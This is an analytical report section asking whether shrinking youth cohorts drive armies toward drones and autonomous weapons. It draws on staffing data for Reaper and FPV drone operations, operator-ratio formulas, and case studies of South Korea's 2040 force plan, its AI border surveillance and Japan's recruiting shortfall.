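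An army may also mechanize for domestic political reasons. *Increased army mechanization reduces the risk of a coup d'état* links greater reliance on armored vehicles to a lower risk of a coup. Causation could run in either direction, since a ruler who feels safe may be more willing to give his officers tanks.

There is thus no cross-country result for armies comparable to the one for factories. A study could add the size of each country's conscript pool to the drone data and test whether a shrinking pool predicts purchases after accounting for threats, income and technology. Until then, the argument that a shortage of people leads armies to buy machines relies on the analogy with industry and on what individual governments do.

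### Other reasons to buy machines

Generals wanted machines before recruits became scarce. In 1969, large baby-boom cohorts were reaching military age and the United States had more young men than its military could use. That year the US Army's chief of staff, William Westmoreland, said he was confident that Americans would welcome technology that could "replace wherever possible the man with the machine".

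Several present-day causes could produce the same purchases as a shortage of recruits. They differ in which armies they would affect most.

| Possible cause | Armies that would buy the most machines |
|---|---|
| Shortage of recruits | Those with shrinking cohorts, even without a new threat |
| Threats | Those with dangerous neighbors, whatever the birth rate |
| Rivals' purchases | Those whose rivals bought machines first |
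| Falling prices | Almost all, at about the same time |
| Arms industries | Those in countries whose companies make drones and want orders |
| Lessons from Ukraine | Almost all, after 2022 |

South Korea fits every row of the table. Its conscription-age cohorts are shrinking, it faces a hostile army that also has drones, it has a large arms industry, and it set its current targets after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. We therefore cannot tell from its plan how much of its demand for machines comes from the shortage of recruits.

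The spread of drones gives some idea of how much causes other than a shortage of people can matter. Olejníček and colleagues compiled counts from several sources, and the number of countries with drones rises from 32 in 2004 to 90 in 2015. The sources define ownership differently, so the true increase may be smaller. Still, birth rates change slowly, and such a rapid spread among countries with both young and old populations looks more like the effect of a new technology becoming available everywhere. Imitation may also have played a part. The chapter *Drone Proliferation in the Twenty-first Century* lists it among the possible reasons for buying drones, along with military need, available technology and type of regime.

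Arms companies have a financial interest in whether armies buy machines. Olejníček and colleagues cite research by the economists Hall and Coyne on how leading manufacturers influence military spending to their advantage. A shrinking cohort gives these companies a good sales argument, and the same argument may persuade a parliament to approve drones that the ministry wanted anyway. Ministers' speeches about demography are therefore poor evidence of what caused a purchase.

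Most of the cross-country research also describes an outdated drone market. Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann wrote *Separating Fact from Fiction in the Debate over Drone Proliferation* when almost a dozen states had armed drones. They expected drones not to be decisive in wars between states, because air defences could shoot them down. Since then, Russia and Ukraine have used large numbers of cheap drones, which can cost far more to shoot down than to build. Technological capacity may also matter less now that an army can buy small drones by the thousand.

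Lower prices make an effect of demography harder to detect, but one could still exist. In the economic model, a machine replaces a worker when the machine becomes cheaper or the worker becomes more expensive. If drones cost a tenth of what they used to, armies with plenty of recruits will buy them too. An army short of recruits should buy even more, and should use them to cut posts instead of adding firepower. The number of posts an army cuts for each machine it buys would therefore be better evidence of a shortage than the number of machines.

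Trade makes the comparison even harder. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, aging countries develop new machines and export them to countries that are not aging. Germany and Japan made more than 80 percent of the industrial robots installed worldwide in 2017. If the same happens with weapons, a young country might buy a drone that exists only because an aging country was short of soldiers. Comparing the two countries' purchases would then understate the effect of aging.

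### Pensions, pay and the defence budget

An aging state may not be able to afford machines, even if a shortage of soldiers makes them attractive. Suppose a government spends 10 percent of national income on pensions and health care for old people and 2.5 percent on defence. If the number of old people rises by half and each receives as much as before, spending on them rises to 15 percent. The increase is twice the defence budget, and there are fewer workers to tax for it. Pensioners vote, and a politician loses less support by delaying drone purchases than by cutting pensions.

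The shortage of young people also makes soldiers more expensive. Suppose an army spends 40 percent of its budget on people, 30 percent on fuel, repairs and training, and 30 percent on equipment. If it has to raise pay by a quarter to keep its volunteers, people take 50 percent. If the total budget and running costs stay the same, only 20 percent is left for equipment, a third less than before. To protect the equipment budget, the army would have to shed a fifth of its people. The shortage gives the army a reason to buy machines but leaves less money for them, so the army could end up with fewer soldiers and no more machines.

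Governments can escape this squeeze if they feel threatened enough. In 2025 NATO members, most of which have aging populations, agreed to raise core defence spending to 3.5 percent of national income by 2035, though many missed the previous target for years. Cheap drones also help, because a ministry can buy thousands for the price of a few fighter aircraft. If longer lives lower interest rates, as in Yango's model, governments could also borrow for weapons more cheaply.

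South Korea's plan will add to the pension bill. Conscripts earn no military pension, but sergeants earn one after twenty years of service. Many of the sergeants who choose long careers from 2028 will qualify in the 2040s, when the cohorts paying for their pensions will be the smallest the country has had.

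## How many people an uncrewed force still needs

Machines ease an army's shortage of soldiers only if each one needs fewer people than it replaces. Remote control moves soldiers away from danger, but the army still needs them to operate the machines. Song points out that uncrewed forces also need people to maintain the machines, analyse the data, run the networks, counter jamming and keep hackers out. According to the fourth premise, these demands push armies from remote control towards autonomous weapons.

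### The people behind a Reaper

A Reaper needs many more people than its pilot and sensor operator. The Air Force counts its drone capacity in combat lines, according to *Unmanned Aerial Systems*, a 2020 report by GAO, the US Congress's auditors. Each line keeps a drone over a region almost around the clock. A line takes four aircraft and 108 people, of whom 49 work at the control station and 59 near the runway overseas, according to *Rethinking the Role of Remotely Crewed Systems in the Future Force*, a 2021 brief from CSIS, a Washington think tank.

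Only 26 of the 108 fly the aircraft. Ten pilots and ten sensor operators take turns at the control station. Three more of each work near the runway, because the satellite signal's round trip of about half a second is too slow for landing by hand. More than half of the 108 are maintainers, and the total excludes the analysts who study the video. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Apples and Oranges* gives an older figure of about 170 people for one Reaper patrol. It puts a patrol by the Global Hawk, a larger surveillance drone, at about 260, including some 160 imagery analysts.

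If software did everything that pilots and sensor operators do, including choosing targets, a combat line would still need 82 people, 24 percent fewer than now. Much of that saving would not require autonomous weapons. Automatic take-off and landing, which the US Army already uses, would remove the six crew members near the runway. CSIS suggests that point-and-click controls would let one person both fly the aircraft and operate its sensors, which would remove ten more. Autonomous attack could then replace at most the remaining ten.

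The US Air Force used drones to expand its surveillance rather than to shrink its surveillance force. The crewed U-2 spy plane kept flying 16,000 to 17,000 hours a year between 2010 and 2017, while Global Hawks, which do similar work, reached more than 32,000. In 2017 Predators (the Reaper's predecessor) and Reapers flew 385,000 hours, about six times as many as all the crewed surveillance aircraft together. Each drone hour took fewer staff than an hour of crewed flight, but commanders used the savings to watch more places. An army short of people would have to keep its surveillance at the current level for drones to reduce its vacancies.

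The Air Force also struggled to fill the new jobs. In September 2019 it had 1,320 of its 1,652 authorized drone pilots and 919 of its 1,277 authorized sensor operators, according to GAO. Officials worried that sensor operators would leave for well-paid private work. The training course had grown from 49 to 83 days, but the Air Force still based its number of instructor positions on the shorter course, and it could not fill even those.

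### Small drones and their teams

A small attack drone needs no runway and few mechanics, but flying one takes several people. Resilience Media, a defence-technology news site, says it takes a team of three to six to operate one first-person-view (FPV) drone, which a pilot steers using its onboard camera. The drone manufacturer RSI Europe says that flying six drones at once takes six complete teams and extra coordination from a higher command. The drones also need at least one reconnaissance team to find targets.

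About 80,000 Ukrainians work in drone operations, according to Kyiv Post's *So Where Does Ukraine Get So Many 'Ace' Drone Pilots From?* Ukraine's specialist drone force advertises about two non-flying jobs for every pilot job. Kyiv Independent's *Russia 'ripping off' Ukraine's drone forces success, Unmanned Systems Forces commander says* quotes the Ukrainian commander as saying that Russia's drone units passed 100,000 people in spring 2026.

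The number of small drones an army buys is a poor guide to how many soldiers they replace, because armies use them up like ammunition. Matlack and Gill (2026) expect Ukraine to produce seven million drones in 2026. If its 80,000 drone personnel used them all, a team of four would use about one a day. Doubling production would let each team attack more often, but the army would still need every team.

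Training takes people too. Ukraine trained more than 5,000 operators in 2025, according to Militarnyi's *More than 5,000 UAV Operators Trained for Ukrainian Defense Forces in a Year*. Richard Drake's 2026 guest commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, *One Operator, Many Platforms*, puts the basic course for one operator at three to four weeks. But enemy countermeasures force armies to update software, sensors and radios every six to twelve weeks, and each update requires more training.

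### How many machines one person can run

A person can run several machines if each one works unattended for long enough. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, expressed this as a formula in 2003:

machines per person = (time a machine can work unattended ÷ time needed to attend to it) + 1

The unattended time ends when the machine's performance falls below an acceptable minimum, for example because it has reached an obstacle and stopped. With ordinary remote control this time is close to zero, so the ratio is about one.

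Suppose a patrol drone flies by itself for 150 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of an operator's attention. While it flies alone, the operator has time to attend to five others, so she can run six. Sixty drones need ten operators on duty at a time. Keeping one post filled day and night takes about five people, because a week has 168 hours and soldiers need leave and training. The sixty drones therefore need about fifty operators.

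The table varies these inputs, which are all illustrative. In two rows, a person also spends 60 seconds approving an attack each time she attends to a drone.

| Case | Seconds unattended | Seconds of attention | Drones per person | Posts for 60 drones | Operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic drone | 150 | 30 | 6 | 10 | 50 |
| Better navigation | 300 | 30 | 11 | 6 | 30 |
| Basic drone, approved attacks | 150 | 90 | 2.7 | 23 | 115 |
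| Better navigation, approved attacks | 300 | 90 | 4.3 | 14 | 70 |

The Air Force needs ten people for each Reaper seat instead of five, which would double every figure in the last column.

### What human approval costs

In the table, requiring human approval more than doubles the number of operators. A state short of people therefore has a reason to loosen that requirement, and the reason can grow stronger as operators have less other work. If better software cut routine attention from 30 seconds to 5, approval would take 60 of the remaining 65 seconds and would be the obvious thing to cut next.

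An army can avoid needing most of these people without changing its rules. If operators spent 10 seconds on each approval instead of 60, the basic drones would need 65 operators instead of 115. A person would still approve every attack but would barely have time to look at the picture. A shortage of operators may therefore weaken human control by rushing operators long before any government permits autonomous attack.

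The table overstates how many operators approval requires, however, because it assumes that every drone has a target whenever someone attends to it. In the third row, that means 15 attacks per drone an hour, or 900 for the whole group. If each basic drone found one target an hour, approving the attacks would take 60 minutes of work an hour, or one extra post. Dropping human approval would then reduce the number of operators only from 55 to 50.

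Attacks also tend to come in bursts. If all sixty drones reached their targets within the same ten minutes, six extra operators would have to be on duty to approve the attacks in time. A commander can bring in more staff for a planned raid but not for a surprise attack. Long-endurance drones could circle while waiting for approval, but a small drone with a nearly empty battery could not. The case for dropping approval is therefore stronger in short, intense battles than in the patrolling and guarding that take up most of an army's time.

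### Overloaded supervisors

Olsen and Wood tested the formula in *Fan-out* (2004) by having people search a maze with simulated robots. Each player had 18 robots available. Players kept an average of 1.5 robots moving when the robots stopped at every obstacle, 2.9 when they bounced off obstacles, and 5.1 when they planned a path around them. In a maze with fewer obstacles, players kept 9.1 of the path-planning robots moving. When the simplest robots moved three times as fast, the ratio of robots to players fell from 2.5 to 0.9, because the robots hit obstacles sooner. An operator ratio measured over open fields may therefore be far too high for fast drones in a city.

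Performance can suffer before an operator runs out of time. Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, asked 12 people to send two, four, six or eight simulated robots into a maze to fetch objects. After eight minutes, the maze "blew up" with any robots still inside. The players also had to find cities on a map, a stand-in for examining a camera picture. They fetched more objects as the number of robots rose to six, but no more with eight, and they lost more robots with six or eight than with two or four. Teams of four to six robots performed best. As the number of robots grew, players became worse at choosing which one to help next.

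Neither the formula nor three alternatives consistently predicted that range. One problem was that people with few robots interfered constantly, which made the robots look less independent than they were. The formula also ignores the time a machine spends waiting for a busy operator. If each basic drone waited 30 seconds, the ratio would fall from 6 to 3.5, and the force would need 90 operators instead of 50. Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010), in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions*, objected that the formula also leaves out false alarms. A false alarm that took 15 seconds each time would raise the number of operators from 50 to 70.

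Some researchers are more optimistic. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), about a military swarm project, reports earlier findings that one person can command eight to twelve robots, and notes that commanding a whole group at once saves attention. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) found some tasks in which performance kept improving as users controlled more robots. But a shared order suits movement better than attack, because an operator who can send forty drones to the same valley with one command still cannot check forty different targets at once.

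Supervisors can also have too little to do. *Direct and Indirect Communication in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (2021) describes the "out-of-the-loop" problem, in which people who are not engaged in a task lose track of it and perform badly. *Attune* (2026), a study of remote robot monitoring, reports that poorly designed displays raise operators' workload and draw their attention to the wrong things. The operator in the earlier example, who watched twelve drones and could stop any attack within fifteen seconds, might fail because she was overloaded or because nothing had happened for hours.

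Automation that works badly can add staff. *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021) describes robots designed to explore tunnels and caves with very little human help. In the first field trial, the supervisor found that the robots sometimes reported the wrong objects in the wrong places. The team later added an operator to help start them up. Similarly, Yevhen Lesin of Ukraine's Nemesis drone brigade, quoted in Euromaidan Press' *One pilot, five bombers*, warned that launching interceptor drones automatically from ground robots increases the number of people needed.

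### Automating movement or automating attack

Most of the savings in these experiments came from better navigation. Olsen and Wood's smartest robots more than tripled how many one operator could control, although people still chose every destination.

Ukraine's Lasar's Group has done something similar in combat. Its heavy bombers fly 35 to 60 kilometres to a target, more than 25 minutes each way. Software handles the journey, and a pilot connects for a few minutes to line up each strike, so one pilot can run up to five bombers. If lining up a strike takes five minutes, the formula gives a ratio of 11, more than twice what the group achieves. Bombers arriving together probably explain part of the difference. Even at five bombers per pilot, the group needs far fewer pilots. Euromaidan Press quotes Andrii Chulyk, whose company sells navigation software for drones, as saying that reconnaissance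 accounts for 70 to 80 percent of the present need for autonomy. In his commentary, Drake also argues for one operator running many machines, with software handling navigation and the operator authorising attacks.

The same is true of much support and guard work. AI that predicts part failures could reduce the number of maintainers, the largest group in a Reaper line. South Korea hopes to guard its border with far fewer soldiers by having software detect intruders and troops respond.

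Analysing video is closer to choosing targets. Will Roper, then the US Air Force's head of acquisition, hoped that algorithms would sift raw video and send people only the objects worth looking at, according to *The Air Force Risks a Drone Pilot Shortage, GAO Finds* (2020). The Air Force would then need many fewer analysts, but the software would determine which vehicles anyone considered attacking, and nobody would see the evidence it discarded, such as a family climbing into a truck an hour earlier.

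Autonomous attack would reduce staffing most where small drones attack in large numbers, since each now needs its own team. But Chulyk estimated that a drone able to find and destroy a target as part of a swarm would cost $2,000 to $3,000, compared with about $700 for a piloted night FPV drone. An FPV drone is destroyed on its first flight, so it can't spread the cost of its software over many flights as a reusable bomber can. The extra cost would pay off if Chulyk's company is right that one automated drone can do the work of up to ten simpler ones on hard missions. Jamming is another reason for armies to pay it, even if they have plenty of pilots.

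Armies may also automate attack before supply because attack is easier to automate. Ukrainian ground robots have to cross cratered, unmarked tracks, and the manufacturer DevDroid lets its robots drive themselves only over short stretches where the radio link fails. Kallenborn (2026), in *Towards Robot Armies?*, finds that technical problems still hold back ground vehicles in general. Supply runs occupy many soldiers and involve no decision to kill, but carrying ammunition through mud is harder for a robot than recognising a tank from the air is for a drone.

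## South Korea: replacing conscripts with sensors, drones and robots

The first four premises are most likely to hold in South Korea. Few countries have cohorts shrinking as fast, and the government has not been willing to draft women or bring back three-year service. The country also makes its own drones and robots, and thousands of its soldiers still watch the border fence, a job that sensors could plausibly take over.

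### Why the army shrank eight years early

South Korea had about 560,000 active-duty troops in 2019. By July 2025 it had only 450,000, as Stars and Stripes (2026), a newspaper for the US military, reports. In 2023 the Korea Institute for Defense Analyses, a state-funded research institute, had predicted that the force would not shrink to 450,000 until 2033. It also expected the force to drop below 400,000 in 2038 if the system stayed the same, Yi reports.

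Falling births do not explain the forecasting error, because the men who turned 20 in 2025 were born in 2005 and forecasters in 2023 knew how many there were. They could not know how many people would volunteer, and the collapse in sergeant recruitment after 2020 fits the timing of the error. For the third year running, the army appointed only about half the new sergeants it had planned, according to *ROTC commissioning at 78 percent, sergeants at half of plan* (Oh Dong-ryong, 2026). The program that trains university students as officers reached 78 percent of its target, even though the army had lowered that target by about 500 over four years.

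Part of the decline was deliberate. In 2018 the government decided to cut the force to 500,000 by 2022 and to shorten army service from 21 months to 18. Therefore, only the last 50,000 of the 110,000 troops lost since 2019 count as a shortage.

### The 2040 plan

Ahn Gyu-back, defence minister until September 2026, wanted a smaller and more professional force by 2040. Song reports most of his targets, and The Asia Business Daily's *Ahn Gyu-baek* gives the split between troops and other staff. The table's current figure for other staff is the total minus active troops.

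| | Now | 2040 target |
|---|---|---|
| Active-duty troops | 450,000 | 350,000 |
| Civilian staff, contractors and standing reservists | 110,000 | 150,000 |
| Total defence personnel | 560,000 | 500,000 |
| Officers and sergeants among active troops | 40% | 63% |
| Guards on the border fence | 22,000 | 6,000 |
| Drones and other uncrewed systems | not disclosed | about 30 times as many |

The total of 560,000 happens to match the number of active troops in 2019, but it includes civilians and reservists.

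On these figures, the military would lose 100,000 active troops and gain 40,000 other staff. Ahn even considered handing all non-combat units to contractors. Guarding the border with AI would save 16,000 posts, the largest saving from automation that the ministry has quantified. Other staff would therefore take over more of the lost soldiers' work than border sensors would. The remaining 44,000 posts would either disappear or pass to machines elsewhere.

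The target of a thirtyfold increase in drones is harder to interpret because the ministry has published neither the current number nor the final one. The target covers aircraft that fly alongside crewed fighters, uncrewed boats and submarines, and reconnaissance and attack drones. In the nearer term, the military plans to produce 110,000 drones by 2029, according to AsiaOne's *South Korea to train 500,000 'drone warriors' to counter North Korea* (2026). Ukraine is expected to produce more than that in an average week of 2026.

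The ministry wants every soldier to learn basic drone skills, so the 500,000 "drone warriors" will not be specialists. Ahn called the drone a "second personal weapon". The 2026 budget of 33 billion won (about $22 million) pays for 11,265 commercial training drones, or one for every 40 active troops. The training may make a small army more dangerous, but it removes no posts, so it is not substitution as measured by posts cut per machine.

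Work behind the front fits the third premise better. Anadolu Ajansı's *South Korean army turns to AI and robotics as its numbers fall* reports that the army has commissioned a study of AI that predicts breakdowns, repair robots, automated warehouses, drone deliveries and self-driving trucks. The army is already testing some of these systems. They would reduce the number of maintenance and supply posts without giving software a greater role in choosing targets.

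### How AI would guard the border

The Demilitarized Zone (DMZ), a strip about four kilometres wide, separates the two Koreas. The 22,000 guards serve at general outposts along the fence on its southern edge, which runs for about 250 kilometres, so there are about 88 guards per kilometre. If keeping one post filled day and night takes five people, at most 18 guards per kilometre are on duty at a time. With 6,000 guards, about five per kilometre would be on duty.

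Fence sensors and cameras have helped these soldiers since the 2010s. The army is now adding software to analyse the video, according to The Asia Business Daily's *The Foundation of National Security Lies in Soldiers*. Such software is useful if it can tell a person from a deer or a swaying branch. Under Ahn's plan, AI would detect anything unusual and mobile troops would respond, so soldiers would no longer have to line the fence.

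A force of 6,000 guards could plausibly catch a lone intruder. A team stationed in the middle of each ten-kilometre stretch and driving at 30 kilometres an hour could reach either end in ten minutes. Keeping 25 teams of ten on duty day and night would take 1,250 soldiers, leaving 4,750 to watch screens, repair equipment and supply the guard posts. Combat units behind the fence would still have to stop a large attack.

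Brigades from the front-line divisions now take turns guarding the border. Dedicated guard groups will take over in the 5th and 22nd Infantry Divisions on 1 October 2027, and the army will assess them before forming larger guard brigades for whole corps, according to Hwang (2026), in *Army plans new GOP security units as border surveillance shifts toward AI*. Whether or not the surveillance software works, the other brigades will then have more time to train for combat.

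South Korea has already found that sensors can replace some fencing along its shores and rivers. In 2018 the ministry reviewed 299 kilometres of barbed-wire fence, according to its *2020 Defence White Paper*. It found that 35 kilometres could be removed at once and another 135 kilometres once surveillance equipment was in place, but that 129 kilometres had to stay. The review does not show that sensors could also replace guards.

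The plan leaves firing to the troops who respond, but the rules for those troops are in dispute. On 30 July 2026 the army's Ground Operations Command was due to start inspecting how all its corps guard the border, according to Edaily's *Military inspects all corps after row over guards with unloaded guns* (2026). It was to begin with I Corps, which had let front-line guards serve with unloaded guns. Two weeks later Ahn visited the 5th Division, which already has an AI guard operations centre, and by Oh Dong-ryong's account told troops to respond to any incident as if by reflex. A soldier who follows that order has little time to question a software alert, so although he would fire the gun himself, he would be relying mostly on the software's assessment.

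### The alarms that soldiers ignored

Three crossings in the 22nd Division's area show how guards and sensors can fail together. In November 2020 a North Korean man climbed the fence without setting off an alarm because of a loose screw in the sensor. Soldiers caught him about 14 hours later. In February 2021 another man swam south and came ashore through a drainage pipe. Military cameras filmed him ten times and alarms went off twice, but the soldier watching the screens dismissed them. On 1 January 2022 the man from the first case climbed the fence again to return to North Korea. Cameras filmed him and an alarm sounded, but the team sent to the fence reported nothing wrong.

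In two of the three cases, the equipment detected the intruder but soldiers then made the wrong decision. That is understandable when almost every alarm is false. If sensors along the whole border raised 500 alarms a day and ten people a year actually crossed, only about one alarm in 18,000 would be real.

If better software removed 99 percent of the false alarms, about five alarms a day would remain. Fewer than one in 180 would be real, but the army could send a team to every alarm. How many guards the system saves therefore depends mostly on the false alarm rate, and the ministry has published no target for it. Engineers can lower that rate by making the software less sensitive, but then it will miss more people. North Korea could also trigger alarms on purpose, for example with balloons, until the guards went back to ignoring them.

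The 2020 case points to another weakness of replacing patrols with sensors. A remote operator sees only that a sensor has raised no alarm and can miss a loose screw that a soldier walking the fence might notice. The army therefore still needs people to inspect the sensors, and a mountain fence will need a lot of inspection in winter.

### The SGR-A1 sentry gun

South Korea has already tried an armed machine on this border. In 2006 Samsung Techwin, then the Samsung group's defence company, unveiled the SGR-A1, a fixed sentry with a machine gun. Its cameras and heat sensors find and track a moving person, and it can then demand a password through a loudspeaker and listen for the answer. The army installed one for a trial at a guard post in the central DMZ in 2010. StrategyPage's *Korea* (2026) dates the border's uncrewed guard towers to the same year.

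People still disagree about whether the SGR-A1 could fire by itself. In 2007 a Samsung engineer told IEEE Spectrum that a human should make the final decision to shoot, but the same article reported that the gun had an automatic mode in which it could make that decision. In 2010 a company spokesman told Stars and Stripes that the robots could watch automatically but not fire automatically. Many later writers have nevertheless cited the gun as an early autonomous weapon.

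Both statements could be true. Samsung may have built the automatic mode and left it out of the guns it delivered, or changed the design between 2007 and 2010. In either case, the remotely operated and autonomous versions probably differed only in software, so nobody could tell them apart by looking. If so, a government could switch from one to the other quickly, without buying anything or telling anyone.

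An autonomous gun in the DMZ could mistake a defector for a raider. The zone seems an easy place to use such a gun because hardly any civilians enter it, but some of the people who cross are North Korean soldiers trying to defect, whom the South wants to receive alive. A defector does not know the password, and on camera he would look the same as a raider, a man in enemy uniform approaching the fence.

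Buyers of the Super aEgis II, a rival gun turret made by the South Korean company DoDAAM, also wanted a person involved. They included the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. A DoDAAM engineer told the BBC in 2015 that the original version could fire automatically, but that customers had asked for safeguards because they feared it might make a mistake. Both Gulf states are rich and have few citizens to recruit, so they had the motive described in the fourth premise, but they still chose human approval.

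### Army TIGER+ and the next steps towards autonomy

Under its modernisation program, Army TIGER+, the army aims to combine soldiers with uncrewed systems throughout the force by 2040. The program's exercise at Yangpyeong on 14 October 2026 had three phases, according to The Straits Times. First, sensors detected hostile drones, an AI system helped assess the threat, and a laser weapon and interceptor drones attacked them. Next, smoke-laying drones and uncrewed vehicles went ahead of the troops into a "kill zone" that enemy drones could reach. Finally, uncrewed reconnaissance vehicles and armoured engineering vehicles crossed obstacles, and soldiers followed to take the objectives.

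The army showed 85 systems, some of them prototypes, on its own training ground. Such a demonstration can show that machines spare soldiers the most dangerous minutes of an advance. To show that machines replace soldiers, the army would have to count everyone needed to run the 85 systems and compare the total with the size of an ordinary unit doing the same task. It now has units that could make this comparison. An uncrewed combat unit formed in January has separate elements for drones, robots, networks, support and other functions, and a squad formed in July tests how soldiers and robots fight together. The army plans 14 types of test unit in all.

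Official plans for autonomy predate the exercise. In a 2022 report, the Ministry of National Defense divided military AI into three stages. In the first, until 2023, software would recognise things, for example in border surveillance. In the second, until 2027, it would also make judgments, in uncrewed combat vehicles and boats. In the third stage, which the ministry labelled "full autonomy" and which would begin in 2028, it would also make decisions, in command and control.

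That schedule is the best evidence for the fourth premise in South Korea, but the label may suggest more autonomy than the ministry intended. One of the systems in the last stage is a tool to support commanders' decisions, which need not choose or attack anything. Shooting down drones, as in the first phase of the exercise, is also the easiest case for autonomous fire, because the targets are uncrewed and arrive too fast for careful deliberation. The ministry is also developing AI-controlled swarms of attack drones, which deserve closer attention.

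South Korean law does not yet settle how much a person must decide when the military uses autonomous systems. The country's general AI law, in force since January 2026, exempts systems used only for defence. The ministry planned to have a separate defence AI act passed by the end of 2026, Lee Jong-yoon reported in October. If that act required human approval, the requirement would apply to the swarms and any successor to the SGR-A1. Without that requirement, ministers could change the rule on human approval by order.

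### Recruits, rivals and exports

Ahn justified the border plan with demography, saying it was "physically impossible" to keep lining the fence with soldiers. The cut in guards does follow from a shortage of people, since its purpose is to free 16,000 soldiers.

The drone purchases have other causes. When Ahn announced the 110,000 drones in June 2026, he talked about North Korea's uncrewed systems and how cheap drones were changing war. He also promised to use only South Korean components, and the ministry said its orders would help build a domestic drone industry. His successor told lawmakers in November that the North was closing the technology gap (Joon Ha Park, 2026, *ROK military has upper hand but North Korea is closing gap*). North Korea is building drones even though it has more than a million people in uniform, so an army on the peninsula can want drones without being short of recruits.

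Exports are another motive. Kim Moon-soo, the conservative whom Lee defeated in the 2025 presidential election, promised AI combat systems and specialised border guard units, The Asia Business Daily reports. In the same program he promised to make South Korea one of the world's four largest arms exporters. A surveillance system that has worked on the DMZ would be easier to sell abroad. Samsung and DoDAAM understood this when the army still had more than 600,000 troops and no shortage, although births had already collapsed and planners could foresee one.

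Politics has also shaped how the army organises its drones. Lee's government dissolved the central drone command after prosecutors tied its flights over North Korea to former president Yoon Suk-yeol's attempt at martial law in December 2024. Individual units will now run their own drones. This probably takes more operators than a central command would, so the government put political safety ahead of saving manpower.

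### A new minister and a smaller budget

Kang Shin-chul became defence minister on 18 September 2026. He had earlier been the presidential office's secretary for defence reform, according to Oh Dong-ryong. In his opening statement at his parliamentary committee hearing, he promised reform and preparation for wars fought with AI but gave no figures for 2040, according to Kim Min-ji's report.

The ministry's actions since then suggest that he kept the plan's direction. On 12 October it opened the first of five AI research centres, where engineers will train robots to clear mines and find hazardous chemicals (Jhoo, 2026, *Korea unveils 1st defense AI center to power next-generation combat systems*). A week later the army told lawmakers about the border brigades. It also promised to turn every unit into an "AI smart unit" by 2034, with one device for paperwork, drone control and target processing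 (Oh Dong-ryong, 2026, *Army to turn all units into 'AI smart units' by 2034*). The target of 6,000 border guards is less secure, because Ahn set it and made it depend on a review at each stage.

A shortage of computing power is one obstacle. The military estimated in April that it needed about 50,000 graphics processors, the chips that run AI, but had about 500, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Only 1% of Needed GPUs Secured, No Place to Store Them*. It had given up buying 320 more because it had nowhere to put them. Security rules bar it from using commercial cloud services, and new bombproof data centres would cost more than 2 trillion won ($1.35 billion). Recognising a person on camera takes much less computing than running a large language model, so the shortage threatens the smart units more than the border system.

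Money is a more immediate problem for the border. In November, lawmakers cut the 2027 budget for upgrading its surveillance system by 90 percent, to 5.1 billion won (about $3.4 million), and the project has in effect stopped, according to Jeon (2026), in *Next year's budget for AI border guarding cut by 90 percent*. Unless the money returns, the first guard groups will start work in October 2027 with much the same equipment as the soldiers they replace. Ahn said in April that nobody need fear a cut in troops "tomorrow" (TASS, *South Korea to pivot to AI border surveillance amid baby shortage*). But the army has already lost 110,000 soldiers since 2019, before most of the machines have arrived. If it also cuts the number of guards at the fence before the sensors are ready, it will have no substitute for them.

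## Japan and Europe: buying machines or calling up more people

South Korea can conscript young men. Japan, whose population is older, has to rely on volunteers because its government holds that the constitution forbids conscription. Most European states gave up conscription between the 1990s and 2011, but several have brought it back since Russia first attacked Ukraine in 2014. If a shortage of young people leads armies to buy machines, as the third premise holds, aging countries should respond in much the same way.

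### Why Japan's forces are short of people

Japan's military, the Self-Defense Forces, had 217,701 people in uniform in March 2026, according to Shimbun Akahata's *Self-Defense Forces fall below 220,000* (2026). The newspaper belongs to the Japanese Communist Party, which opposes the country's military build-up, but the figure comes from the defence ministry. The authorized strength is 247,154, so 12 percent of posts are empty.

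Japan has filled 97.5 percent of its sergeants' posts but only 57.8 percent of those in the ranks below. It keeps enough people who want a military career but attracts too few recruits. In South Korea, by contrast, conscription fills the lowest ranks, but the army struggles to find sergeants.

Falling births explain only part of Japan's recruiting shortfall. Between fiscal 2014 and 2024, applications fell by 42 percent and recruits by 31 percent, according to the defence ministry's *Issues in Strengthening the Personnel Base* (2026). The number of 18-year-olds fell by only about a tenth in that decade. The ministry had also raised the maximum age for recruits from 26 to 32 in 2018, which brought the pool back to about its 1994 size, 17.3 million people. The forces took in 11,177 recruits in fiscal 2025, or about one for every 1,550 people in that pool.

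Demography does more harm to recruitment through the job market. Most privates join straight from school, and in 2024 employers offered 3.7 jobs for every school leaver looking for one, up from 1.28 in 2014. More than 85 percent of young people now go on to some form of higher education. The armed forces therefore face much more competition for the few who look for work straight after school.

Japan's Self-Defense Forces also lose many of the people they recruit. About 5,620 members left early in fiscal 2024, more than half as many as joined that year, and around half of those who left had served less than five years. Some may have left because of overwork. A senior defence official admitted that understaffed units keep going only because their members do too much, according to Ifeng's *Short of recruits, Japan's Self-Defense Forces plan more drones and AI* (2026), which reprints a report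 from the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao.

Harassment has probably put off some applicants too. AFP's *Japan aims to boost women troops as it struggles to enlist* (2026) recalls the former soldier who went on YouTube to describe her sexual assault after the military dropped its investigation. Akahata blames both this scandal and the 2015 laws that let Japan fight in defence of its allies. Applications fell after those laws passed, but job offers for school leavers more than doubled over the same period, so the timing does not show that the laws were responsible.

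Better pay seems to help recruitment. A new recruit with a high school education now earns about 250,000 yen a month, 10,000 more than before. In fiscal 2025 the defence ministry created or raised more than 30 allowances, and it has been giving troops private rooms, according to its progress report of March 2026. Recruitment rose by 1,453 that year, and the defence minister, Shinjiro Koizumi, credited the better conditions, according to J-CAST News' *Koizumi reports more than 10,000 recruits for the first time in three years* (2026).

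The recruitment figures are consistent with his explanation. Applications for the two main enlisted routes barely rose, but the share of applicants who enlisted increased from 21 to 23.5 percent. At the old rate, the extra applicants would have supplied fewer than 300 of the 1,310 additional recruits on those routes. Candidates who pass often take another job, and higher pay would persuade some of them to choose the military instead. Easier selection would also raise the share of applicants who enlist.

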